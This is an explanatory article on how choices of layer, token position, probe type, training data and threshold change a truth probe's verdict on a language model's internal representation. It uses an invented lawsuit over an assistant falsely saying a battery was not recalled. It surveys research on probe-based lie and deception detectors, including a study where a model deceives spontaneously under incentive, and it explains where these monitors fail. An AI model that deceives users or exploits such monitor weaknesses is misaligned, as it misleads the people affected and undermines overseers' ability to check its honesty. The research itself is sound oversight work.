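# Analytic flexibility in truth probes: how the choice of layer, token, probe, training data and threshold can change the verdict

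## What a truth probe is and what its user has to choose

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and scores whether the model represents a statement as true or false. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have trained classifiers on internal activity since about 2015, at first to detect grammatical properties and later to detect truth. Anyone who builds a truth probe has to choose a layer, a token, a type of probe, training data and a threshold, and different reasonable choices can produce opposite verdicts on the same statement.

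Researchers probe a model's internal activity because it sometimes conflicts with the model's output. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a language model asked whether Sting is a police officer gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a probe on its internal activity gave a probability of 0.9 that "yes" was incorrect. The accuracy gained by using a probe varies a lot between datasets. On one set of true and false factual claims, direct questions to the older model GPT-J gave 50.4% accuracy and a probe gave 71.0%. On a set of yes-or-no search questions, direct questions gave 61.8% and a probe gave 62.5%.

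### An invented dispute

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant about a battery pack, and the assistant replies, "This battery has not been recalled." But the manufacturer had recalled it. The battery catches fire and the customer sues. Both sides agree that the statement was false but disagree about whether the model represented it as false when it produced it, so each hires an expert to find out.

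Both experts receive a copy of the model and the log of the conversation, and both train a truth probe. For the disputed sentence a probe can give one of three verdicts: represented as true, represented as false, or undecided. The customer's expert would like the second, and the company's expert would like the first. (What either verdict would prove in law about knowledge or intent is a separate question.)

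### Layers, tokens and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The battery sentence might become seven tokens: "This", "battery", "has", "not", "been", "recalled" and the full stop. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of steps called layers, numbered from input to output.

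Each layer adds something to each list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, slightly simplified, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP

where h(ℓ) is the list for a token after layer ℓ. The attention part mainly brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network) transforms each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In the usual chat model, attention reaches only backwards, so the activation at "battery" cannot reflect the "not" that comes two words later.

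Even a small model produces a lot of data. Gemma 3 4B, the model in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per activation. The seven tokens of the battery sentence therefore produce 238 activations, or about 609,000 numbers. That study kept activations from only one token position, the last before the model began its answer. An expert in the battery case would have to make a similar selection.

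### How a linear probe works

The commonest truth probe is linear, and one line of arithmetic describes it:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is calculated by multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. The bias b is a single number added to this sum. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as the probe's probability that the model represents the statement as true.

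For example, if h = (0.3, 0.8, 1.2), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.4. Adding b gives −0.6, and the sigmoid of −0.6 is about 0.35. A real probe on Gemma 3 4B does the same sum with 2,560 terms. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction".

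To train the probe, an analyst collects statements with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true), runs each one through the model and stores the activation. An optimiser then adjusts the weights w and bias b to reduce the average error, where the error is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. The language model's own weights do not change. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical recipe. It takes the activation of the final token at a given layer, subtracts the average activation, and fits the weights without a bias over 1,000 training steps, using 70% of the statements for training and 30% for testing.

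To apply the finished probe, the expert runs the battery conversation through the model, takes the activation at the chosen layer and position, and computes p. If p is 0.35, the verdict is "represented as false" with a cut-off of 0.5 but "represented as true" with a cut-off of 0.3.

Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's measured performance depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe, and the dataset the analyst uses to train and test the probe. In the battery case, the experts have full control over the probe and its dataset but no say over the model or its training data.

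A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that it played any part in the model's answer. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use a signal that a probe can decode.

### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually summarize a probe's quality by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly drawn positive example a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. For a truth probe, the positives are normally true statements and the negatives false ones.

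Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false statements 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement has the higher score in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The AUROC is also the area under a curve, which is where the "curve" in its name comes from. The curve plots the share of true statements that score above the cut-off against the share of false statements that do, as the cut-off moves through all its possible values.

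A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a value below 0.5 still indicates separation between the two groups, but in the opposite direction from the expected one. A probe with such a value tends to score false statements above true ones.

Inversion happens in practice. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on conversations in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. On ordinary true and false claims, this probe had an AUROC of about 0.28. Reversing its sign would raise that to about 0.72, but an analyst can't tell from a single score, such as 0.35, whether a probe is inverted. The analyst can only find out by testing the probe on labelled examples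 that resemble the disputed sentence.

More generally, AUROC describes a set of examples, while the two experts disagree about a single statement. Halving all six scores in the example above would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC of 8/9, unchanged. But every score would then be below 0.5, and a threshold there would class all six statements as false. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses AUROC as its main measure because it needs no threshold, but concedes that a detector in real use would need strict limits on false alarms.

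A probe that ranks nearly all pairs correctly can still misclassify many individual statements when the cut-off is strict. *Social Priors* (2026) tested a frozen truth probe (trained once and then left unchanged) inside 15 versions of Qwen3-32B. The median AUROC was 0.96, but with a cut-off strict enough to hold false alarms to 1%, the probe caught a median of only 50% of positives. With false alarms held to 5%, the median was 76%. The 1% figure is rough because each test used 200 statements, so one or two of them decide where the cut-off falls.

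How far a user can trust a probe's flag also depends on the proportion of false statements in the data. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), on errors in models' use of software tools, counts AUROC's independence from the proportion of errors as a merit. That independence is convenient for comparing models, but a user judging one flagged statement needs to take the proportion into account. For example, a detector might flag half of all falsehoods and 1% of truths. If 5,000 of 10,000 statements are false, it flags 2,500 falsehoods and 50 truths, so a flag is right 98% of the time. If only 100 are false, the AUROC is the same, but the detector flags 50 falsehoods and 99 truths, so a flag is right about a third of the time.

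The same problem arises in medicine. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) compared radiologists reading bowel scans with and without software assistance. With the software, two of the readers identified over 20 percentage points more of the patients with polyps, but they also raised 15 and 11 points more false alarms among healthy patients, and their AUROC fell. It fell partly because of the awkward way radiologists assign confidence scores, which has no direct counterpart in probing. But AUROC can mislead in probing too, because it averages over cut-offs that nobody would use.

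The battery experts must apply a general finding to a particular case, which lawyers call group-to-individual (G2i) inference. *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) distinguishes "framework" evidence, which reports what research has found about a class of cases, from "diagnostic" evidence, which applies the finding to the case at hand. A probe's AUROC on a thousand test statements is framework evidence, while its verdict on "This battery has not been recalled" is diagnostic evidence. A high AUROC alone does not show that this verdict is correct.

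### The five choices

To get from the model to a verdict, each expert must choose, in roughly this order:

1. **The layer.** Gemma 3 4B would offer 34 of them, and the probe normally reads one.
2. **The token position.** The expert can read the activation at "recalled", at the full stop or elsewhere, or average over the whole sentence.
3. **The type of probe.** Logistic regression, the method set out above, is one of several ways of finding a direction w, and some probes are not linear at all.
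4. **The training data.** The labelled statements might be facts about cities, claims about products, or a model's own honest and dishonest replies.
5. **The threshold.** The expert has to decide which scores count as "true", which as "false", and whether a band in the middle counts as "undecided".

Published work gives no single default. Ying and colleagues compare their design with three earlier ones. The first trained logistic regression on every token of a set of empirical claims. The second took the difference between the average true and average false activation at the last token. The third used an unsupervised method on pairs of contrasting statements, also at the last token. Ying and colleagues instead use logistic regression on the average activation over all tokens. They searched over layers, probe types and ways of handling tokens, and kept the combination with the best average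 AUROC across several kinds of truth. This is ordinary and sensible practice, because they had labelled data to judge by and were not using the result to decide whether a disputed sentence was true. An expert in a lawsuit can run the same search while watching the disputed sentence's score.

A specification is one complete set of choices, from training data to threshold. Three reasonable options at each of the five steps give 243 specifications.

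### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* for the many decisions that researchers make while collecting and analysing data, and showed how easily this freedom produces false findings. For probes, the term covers any defensible choice by the analyst that can change the result.

The word "defensible" matters in that definition. Simmons and colleagues reviewed roughly 30 articles to see how psychologists treat reaction times too fast to be genuine. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, and others dropped everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives the result they prefer. Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity about the right decision combined with the desire for a particular finding,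 and explicitly not to malice. The problem may be worse in experiments on AI systems, where, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), many choices are easy to vary, affect the results and have no principled default.

It would be a mistake, though, to picture only an expert who tries everything and reports the winner. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, separate four situations. Write y for the data, φ for the analyst's choices and T for the resulting test:

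- T(y): only one test is in play.
- T(y; φ): the analyst fixes the choices φ before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the analyst runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the analyst runs many tests and reports the best. This is "fishing".

In the battery case, fishing would mean that the company's expert trains forty probes, finds six that classify the sentence as true, and reports one of the six. A data-dependent single test looks far more respectable. Suppose the customer's expert plots the model's activations word by word, notices a sharp change after "not", and decides to probe the last word, where the negation has taken effect. The expert then runs one probe there and gets "represented as false". The reasoning is good, but if the plot had shown no such change, the same expert might have averaged over the sentence for an equally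 good reason, and perhaps got a different verdict.

The customer's expert could truthfully testify that they had not tried other probes and hidden the results. Gelman and Loken observe that researchers defend themselves this way, by saying that they did only one analysis of the data they saw, and that this defence does not address the problem. Their statistics do not apply directly to the battery case, because they concern p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and a probe verdict is not a p-value. But the battery case has the same problem, because the expert's method depended on the data it was supposed to judge.

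They also say the problem would be minor where real differences are large, samples are large and measurements vary little. Similarly, it would be minor for a probe if nearly every reasonable specification gave the same verdict on a sentence, since it would then hardly matter which one an expert had picked, or why. Running all the reasonable specifications, a practice known as multiverse analysis, is a way to check whether they agree.

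## Which layer is read

An analyst who probes Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model made by Meta, has 32 layers to choose from. Test scores may not narrow the choice much, because a truth probe can classify simple statements almost perfectly at most of those layers. Two such probes can still disagree about a sentence that contains "not", such as the battery sentence.

### A probe at every layer

Earlier studies of truth directions usually analyzed only one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a separate linear probe at every layer of four models, two from Meta's Llama family (28 and 32 layers) and two from Google's Gemma family (26 and 42 layers). They sorted their statements into nine tasks of 1,000 to 2,000 each, with half of the statements in each task true. The last column below describes Llama-3.1-8B.

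| Task | Content of the statement | Layers where a probe trained on the task begins to work |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact: "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle |
| F1 | One negated fact: "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Early to middle |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a country | Early to middle |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a country | Late |
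| F5 | The same for two countries and six cities | Late |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation: "37 + 15 = 52." | Late |
| A2, A3 | Two or three arithmetic operations | Late |

F3 looks like a counting task but behaves like F2, probably because the model can check two cities one by one without counting. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, performance dropped, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. Even at its best layers, a probe trained on F4 reaches an AUROC of only about 0.8. Arithmetic becomes readable at later layers than simple facts do. The A1 probe has an AUROC of about 0.65 at layer 12 but separates right sums from wrong ones well by layer 25.

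The best layer for the battery sentence would therefore depend on how the model reached its answer. If the model learned of the recall in training, the sentence resembles F1. If the recall covered only certain serial numbers and the model had to compare numbers, the sentence is closer to the counting and arithmetic tasks, and a middle layer might not yet hold a usable signal.

The choice of layer matters even for simple facts when the test sentences differ in form from the training sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain city statements (F0) classifies other plain city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. However, the same kind of probe is almost completely inverted on the negated statements in F1 at layers 4 to 10, with an AUROC of about 0. By the middle layers, the probe works on both kinds of statement.

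In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's, which were among the first truth probes, failed on negated versions of the statements. The layer-by-layer results show that the same training recipe can fail at layer 8 and succeed in the middle of the network. Poulis and colleagues suspect that probes at early layers pick up surface features of the sentence.

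### Why negation turns a probe upside down

The surface feature here is polarity, whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that true and false statements differ along two directions in activation space. Along the general direction, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false statements on the other, whatever the polarity. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, the two sides swap when the sentence is negated. They found both directions in several models, including LLaMA3-8B.

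A simplified formula shows how the two directions can invert a probe. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then

activation = average + τ·t_G + τ·π·t_P

Among affirmative sentences π is +1, so true and false statements differ along t_G + t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns roughly that sum as its weights, w. For a negated sentence the activation departs from the average by τ·t_G − τ·t_P, and multiplying this by w gives

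score = τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two directions. If t_G is longer, true negated statements get positive scores, as they should. If t_P is longer, they get negative ones. If the lengths are equal, every score is zero and the probe has nothing to go on.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction accounts for in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounts for about 0.38 and the general one for about 0.10. At layer 12 the shares are about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 the general direction has the larger share while the polarity-dependent share is shrinking. With these shares, the formula predicts a probe that is inverted at layer 7, near chance around layer 12 and correct by layer 16. This fits the inversion at layers 4 to 10 and the later recovery, but only approximately, since logistic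 regression does not learn exactly the difference between two averages.

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition inside the model and is not a universal property of how models represent truth. This is a criticism of the title claim in *Truth is Universal*, but it does not undermine the paper's practical remedy, which is to learn the general direction specifically. Bürger and colleagues used this method to build a detector that caught simple lies with 95% accuracy and more realistic ones with 82%.

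On a rival account, the model matters more than the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes in eight Llama models on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in the weakest model, Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

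The test on Llama-3.1-8B used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Its two failures may therefore be due as much to the layer as to the model, and repeating the test at layer 16 or 20 would help separate the two explanations. The 70B result, from layer 33, is encouraging for anyone probing a large model at a middle layer. However, it does not rule out inversion at earlier layers of the same model, and the layer-by-layer study only covered models up to 9 billion parameters.

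### Opposite verdicts on the battery sentence

The battery case can illustrate how this would happen between two experts. Nobody has run the probes described below, and the figures for layer 16 are invented.

Suppose the model represents "This battery has not been recalled" as false. The sentence is false, so τ = −1, and it is negated, so π = −1.

1. Both experts train on affirmative product statements such as "This kettle has been recalled", with true and false examples.
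2. Both test their probes on more affirmative statements and get an AUROC close to 1.
3. The company's expert reads layer 7. Taking the variance shares as rough stand-ins for the squared lengths, the score is −(0.10 − 0.38) = +0.28. The sigmoid turns this into 0.57, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the verdict is "represented as true".
4. The customer's expert reads layer 16. If the squared lengths there were 0.35 and 0.10, the score would be −(0.35 − 0.10) = −0.25. The sigmoid gives 0.44, and the verdict is "represented as false".

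A third expert at layer 12 would get a score of about zero and could report "undecided". If the model had represented the sentence as true, the scores would have the opposite signs, and the layer-7 reading would favor the customer instead.

The customer's lawyer could easily expose the layer-7 probe in cross-examination by asking for its AUROC on labelled negated statements. The AUROC would be close to 0, so nobody could then defend the choice of layer 7 for this sentence. But this test only works if somebody thinks of negation. A sentence can differ from the training statements in many other ways (a hedge, a conditional, a customer's name), and an expert would have to guess which of them might matter at which layer.

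### Rules for picking a layer

An expert can also bind themselves to a rule for choosing the layer. Researchers use several, and each leaves some room for choice.

An analyst can use activation patching to find the layer where an activation affects the model's output. The analyst runs the model on a true statement and stores the activations, then runs it on a matching false statement with one stored activation swapped in. If the output moves towards "true", the activation at that layer and token carries something the model uses. Marks and Tegmark chose their layer this way for *The Geometry of Truth*. The method is attractive in a legal dispute because it ties the reading to something that influences the model's behaviour. But the analyst still has to choose the pairs of statements and decide how large a shift counts when several neighbouring layers produce one.

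The variance ratio, which both Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues used, compares the distance between true and false statements with the spread within each group. For a layer ℓ it is

R(ℓ) = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false)

Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of the true and false statements at that layer, μ is the overall average, and each Var is the variance within one group. The squared double bars mean the squared difference averaged over all the numbers in the activation. For example, if an activation had only one number, which averaged 2 for true statements and 0 for false ones with a variance of 0.5 in each group, R would be (1 + 1)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 2. The analyst computes R at every layer and picks the layer with the highest value.

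This rule still leaves room for choice, because the layer it selects can depend on which labelled statements the researcher includes. When Poulis and colleagues computed the ratio for their own tasks, it peaked at different layers for different tasks. In Llama-2-7B, Bao and colleagues saw a peak only for Spanish-to-English translations, with very little separation on the other topics. They still needed a layer for that model, and used layer 12. A high ratio also does not show whether the separation would survive negation. The rule led to layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the polarity-dependent direction is as strong as the general one.

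The most direct way to choose a layer is to train a probe at each one, score the probes on held-out labelled data, and keep the layer with the best score. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used a version of this rule to rebuild a set of published probes in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. They took the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. For two probes designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, this gave layers 4 and 5. Von Klinski and colleagues judged these too early and instead chose the layers that did best on a separate set of role-played lies, which were 22 and 36.

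They explained the switch, pointed out that it matched the original designers' procedure, and published the results for both sets of layers. The table gives some of the AUROCs, with correct answers as the positive class.

| Probe | Layer | Answers given in character | False belief assigned to a character | False answer obeys a format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 4 | 0.645 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
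| Same | 22 | 0.862 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Built from "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 5 | 0.470 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| Same | 36 | 0.196 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The first test compares ordinary correct answers with false ones that the model gave while playing a character such as a flat-earther. In the second, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. In the third, the correct answer breaks an instruction about brackets and the wrong answer follows it.

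Moving the first probe from layer 4 to layer 22 makes it clearly better on answers given in character, but on the format test it goes from chance to strongly inverted. Moving the second probe from layer 5 to layer 36 makes its ranking perfectly inverted on one test and nearly perfect on another. Readers of the study can see both layers, but an expert witness could make the same switch and leave the first layer out of the report.

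When the validation statements are easy, many layers may tie for the top score, and the rule then picks the earliest. A probe for plain city statements is already near perfect at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, so the rule could choose a layer in the band where the probe reverses true and false for negated statements.

Analysts also have to decide which probe and which score to use when selecting a layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest of 32 layers with the best cross-validated AUROC. It selects the layer with a mass-mean probe, whose weights are the difference between two group averages, because this is quick to compute, and uses logistic regression only to check the choice. Other groups select with logistic regression, or by accuracy instead of AUROC. The data used for selection can differ too, and different layers of the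 same model can all be defensible choices. Ying and colleagues, who searched across several kinds of truth, stored only about every fifth layer to save computing and settled on layer 33. Von Klinski and colleagues used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the layers in their main results range from 18 to 36.

Always reading the layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth would remove the search. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probing accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset it tested, which gives some support to a rule such as reading the halfway layer. In Llama-3.1-8B that would be layer 16, safely past the transition. But "the middle" covers a wide range of layers. Layer 33 of 80 is at about 41% of depth, and the same fraction of 32 layers is layer 13, just after the toss-up at layer 12. Arithmetic becomes readable later still. A fixed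 fraction is useful mainly because an expert can commit to it before seeing any activations, but the layer it picks out may well be a poor one for the sentence in dispute.

Averaging over layers avoids having to choose a single one. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages a probe's raw score (its total before the sigmoid) over the layers to predict whether a model's answer will be truthful before the model writes it. This had the highest AUROC of the methods compared in 23 of 24 pairings of six models with four benchmarks. Giving some layers more weight than others added little, so researchers can avoid choosing weights with little loss.

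Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use six layers spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. For their simpler deception probes, they train one probe per layer and average those with a training loss below 0.6. This filter is lenient, since a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. It also wouldn't remove inverted probes, because an early-layer probe can fit its affirmative training statements very well. In a 32-layer model, the six layers would be roughly 10, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 29, so one would fall inside the inverted band and the others would probably outweigh it in the average.

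When an analyst averages probe scores across layers, the verdict can depend on whether they apply the sigmoid before or after averaging. Suppose one layer gives a raw score of +6 and five layers give −1 each. The mean is about +0.17, which the sigmoid turns into 0.54, or "represented as true". If the analyst applies the sigmoid to each score first and then averages, the result is 0.39, or "represented as false".

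### When a full layer curve settles the matter

An expert could report every layer instead of choosing one. This requires plotting the disputed sentence's score at each layer, along with the probe's AUROC at each layer on labelled statements of the same form. In the battery example, the labelled statements would be negated statements about products.

If the sentence stays on the same side of the threshold at every layer where the probe classifies the labelled statements well, the choice among those layers did not produce the verdict. The curves can also settle some cases where the verdict changes between layers. Suppose the probe classifies the battery sentence as true at layers 4 to 10 and false from layer 14 onwards, and it swaps true and false for the labelled negated statements at exactly layers 4 to 10. Both sides then have a reason to discard the early readings, regardless of which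 side those readings support.

When probes at two layers do equally well on the labelled statements but give opposite verdicts, their AUROCs provide no reason to prefer either layer. The defensible verdict is "undecided", and an expert who reports only one of the two layers is hiding the disagreement.

Counting the layers that classify a sentence as false, say 20 out of 32, can overstate the evidence, because each layer builds on the output of the one before and so the layers are not independent. Poulis and colleagues compared the directions that their probes learned at different layers and found that, for the simple factual tasks, late-layer probes point in similar directions while early ones do not. Agreement among fifteen late layers may therefore add little to the result from one of them.

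Agreement across layers is even weaker evidence when no layer works well. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting two cities has an AUROC of only 0.57 on counting five, while a probe trained directly on five gets 0.82. If the battery question required the model to count or compare, a probe trained on plain facts might perform close to chance at every layer, and getting the same verdict from each layer would mean very little.

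A layer curve also applies to only one way of presenting the text. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions learned from the two versions were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements about single facts performed much worse on the other version, but only at particular layers. In the battery case, the disputed sentence follows a customer's question in a chat. A curve drawn from bare statements could show a high AUROC at a layer where the probe fails on that conversation.

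## Which token positions are read and how they are pooled

At each layer, the battery sentence produces seven activations, one per token. A 200-token reply containing the sentence produces 200. The expert can read one activation or combine several.

Because attention reaches only backwards, the activations at "This", "battery" and "has" are identical in "This battery has been recalled" and "This battery has not been recalled", so no probe can tell the true sentence from the false one at those tokens. An early activation may still help predict later text. If the customer asked "Has this battery been recalled?", the activation at the question mark may already indicate the coming answer.

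Late tokens can draw on the whole sentence, so *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats the last token as a summary of everything before it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for combining several positions, which is called pooling, because the model compresses and filters earlier information as it processes the text, so several positions together can hold a signal that no single one retains.

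| What the expert reads | In the battery case | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the statement | The full stop after "recalled" | The signal travels forward to the punctuation |
| Last token of the prompt | The end of the customer's question | The activations reveal a false answer before the reply begins |
| Exact answer token | "not" or "recalled" | Somebody can say which word decides whether the reply is correct |
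| Mean over the response | All 200 tokens equally | The signal runs through the whole reply |
| Maximum | The highest-scoring token | One strong score is evidence and not a stray |
| All but the last few tokens | The first 195, say | The ending holds nothing useful |
| Follow-up question | A token after an added "Was that true?" | The question brings out the earlier state without changing it |

Dropping the last five tokens is probably harmless in a long reply, but if the reply is only the battery sentence, just "This battery" remains.

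### The signal at the exact answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared token positions. They had four models answer questions from ten datasets in free text and labelled each answer correct or wrong. They trained a logistic regression probe at each position to separate correct from wrong answers, using validation data to choose the best layer for each position. They define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring any later text. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford".

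The table gives some of their AUROCs.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Second-to-last token | Last token | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias (whom a pronoun refers to) | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
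| Mistral-7B, film roles | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Probing at the exact answer works best in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin. But the position hardly matters on film roles, and in the last row the end of the question works best. Across the tokens of a reply, the signal is typically strong just after the prompt, fades, peaks at the exact answer, then drops and partly recovers towards the end.

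These probes predict whether an answer is correct, but the battery experts want to know whether the model represents it as true. A model can represent a wrong answer as true, and a probe trained on correctness would classify that answer as an error.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later traced the source of the signal at the exact answer in 12 models. They blocked attention from the key words of the question to all later tokens and checked whether the probe's verdict on the answer changed. The probe's output shifted a lot for some answers and hardly moved for others, even when they deleted the question. The answers with large shifts were more often accurate and about well-known things. The rest were more often about obscure things, and the signal for them came from the answer's own text. The recall of a little-known battery probably resembles the obscure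 cases, so a probe at "recalled" might be responding more to the reply's wording than to anything the model had learned about that battery.

The end of the prompt can be a poor place to look for deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. At layer 35, a probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.981 when it read the response tokens, but only 0.604 when it read the last prompt token. Orgad and colleagues point out that a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The activation at the end of the question is identical in both runs, so a probe that reads it cannot separate the right answer from the wrong one.

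The last prompt token can matter to the model's behaviour even if probes score low there. When Luikham added directions to the model's activations to make it more or less deceptive, the directions taken from that token worked best.

### The last-token assumption

Reading the final token works well when the claim has just ended. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probed three models on true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each text ended with the answer, and the last token gave AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.969. Averaging over the answer's tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016, and taking the maximum lowered it by 0.051 to 0.101. The comparison puts the maximum at a slight disadvantage, because they fitted the direction at last tokens and then applied it to every token.

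Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, say it is wrong to assume that the signal sits at the last token. They divide a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" at "Latvia". The words before it make no claim that could be true or false, so a sound probe should give no verdict on "The", "city" or "of". They tested a probe based on the difference between average activations for true and false statements, and let it abstain using conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to work out which scores are typical of each class. The probe still confidently labelled words that came before any claim.

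In one example, a false statement about a city came with extra text that ended in a question mark. The probe gave 0.39 at the full stop, which correctly meant "false", but 0.95 at the question mark, which meant "true". Two experts using the same probe, layer and model could therefore get opposite verdicts if they disagreed about where the text ends.

Their alternative, sAwMIL, learns which tokens matter. It builds on multiple-instance learning, in which the analyst labels a whole group of items (here, the tokens of a sentence) without labelling each one. Training has three stages:

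1. A linear classifier looks for the most informative tokens in the sentences that have the target label, such as "true".
2. The method marks the highest-scoring tokens as positive, provided they belong to the part where the claim is made, and marks all others as negative.
3. A second linear classifier trains on these token labels and forgets which sentence each token came from.

sAwMIL combines the outputs of separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither" into one verdict. Across 16 models and three datasets, it beat a comparable three-way probe trained only on last tokens in 46 of 48 cases. The last-token probe came close when it read only the last token but fell behind when it was applied to whole sentences. sAwMIL's main advantage is therefore that users don't need to know where the claim ends.

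But the second training stage needs somebody to mark where the claim is made. That is easy for statements built from a template like "The city of X is in Y". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only simple statements of this kind, not multi-turn conversations.

An expert might also show a court the sentence with each word coloured by its score. The colours depend heavily on how the probe was trained. A probe trained on sentence averages or final tokens tends to give middling scores to many words, and it can give its highest score to a word that is not wrong. A probe trained on labels for individual tokens can pick out only the wrong word, at least on text like its training data. Giving every token the label of its sentence works badly for plain facts, because the same opening words are then labelled true in one sentence and false in another.

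### One sentence in a 200-token reply

Suppose the assistant's reply is 200 tokens long, with greetings, charging advice and the battery sentence in the middle. If the decisive span is seven tokens, it makes up 3.5% of the reply. That is close to the share reported in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), where a randomly chosen token of an answer fell inside the decisive span 3.9% of the time in the paper's data.

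For pooling, it helps to reverse the probe's sign so that a high score means "false". Let s_t be the raw score at token t, before the sigmoid. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several common rules:

- Mean: (s_1 + … + s_n)/n.
- Maximum: the largest s_t.
- Maximum of rolling means: average the scores in every window of T neighbouring tokens and keep the highest average.
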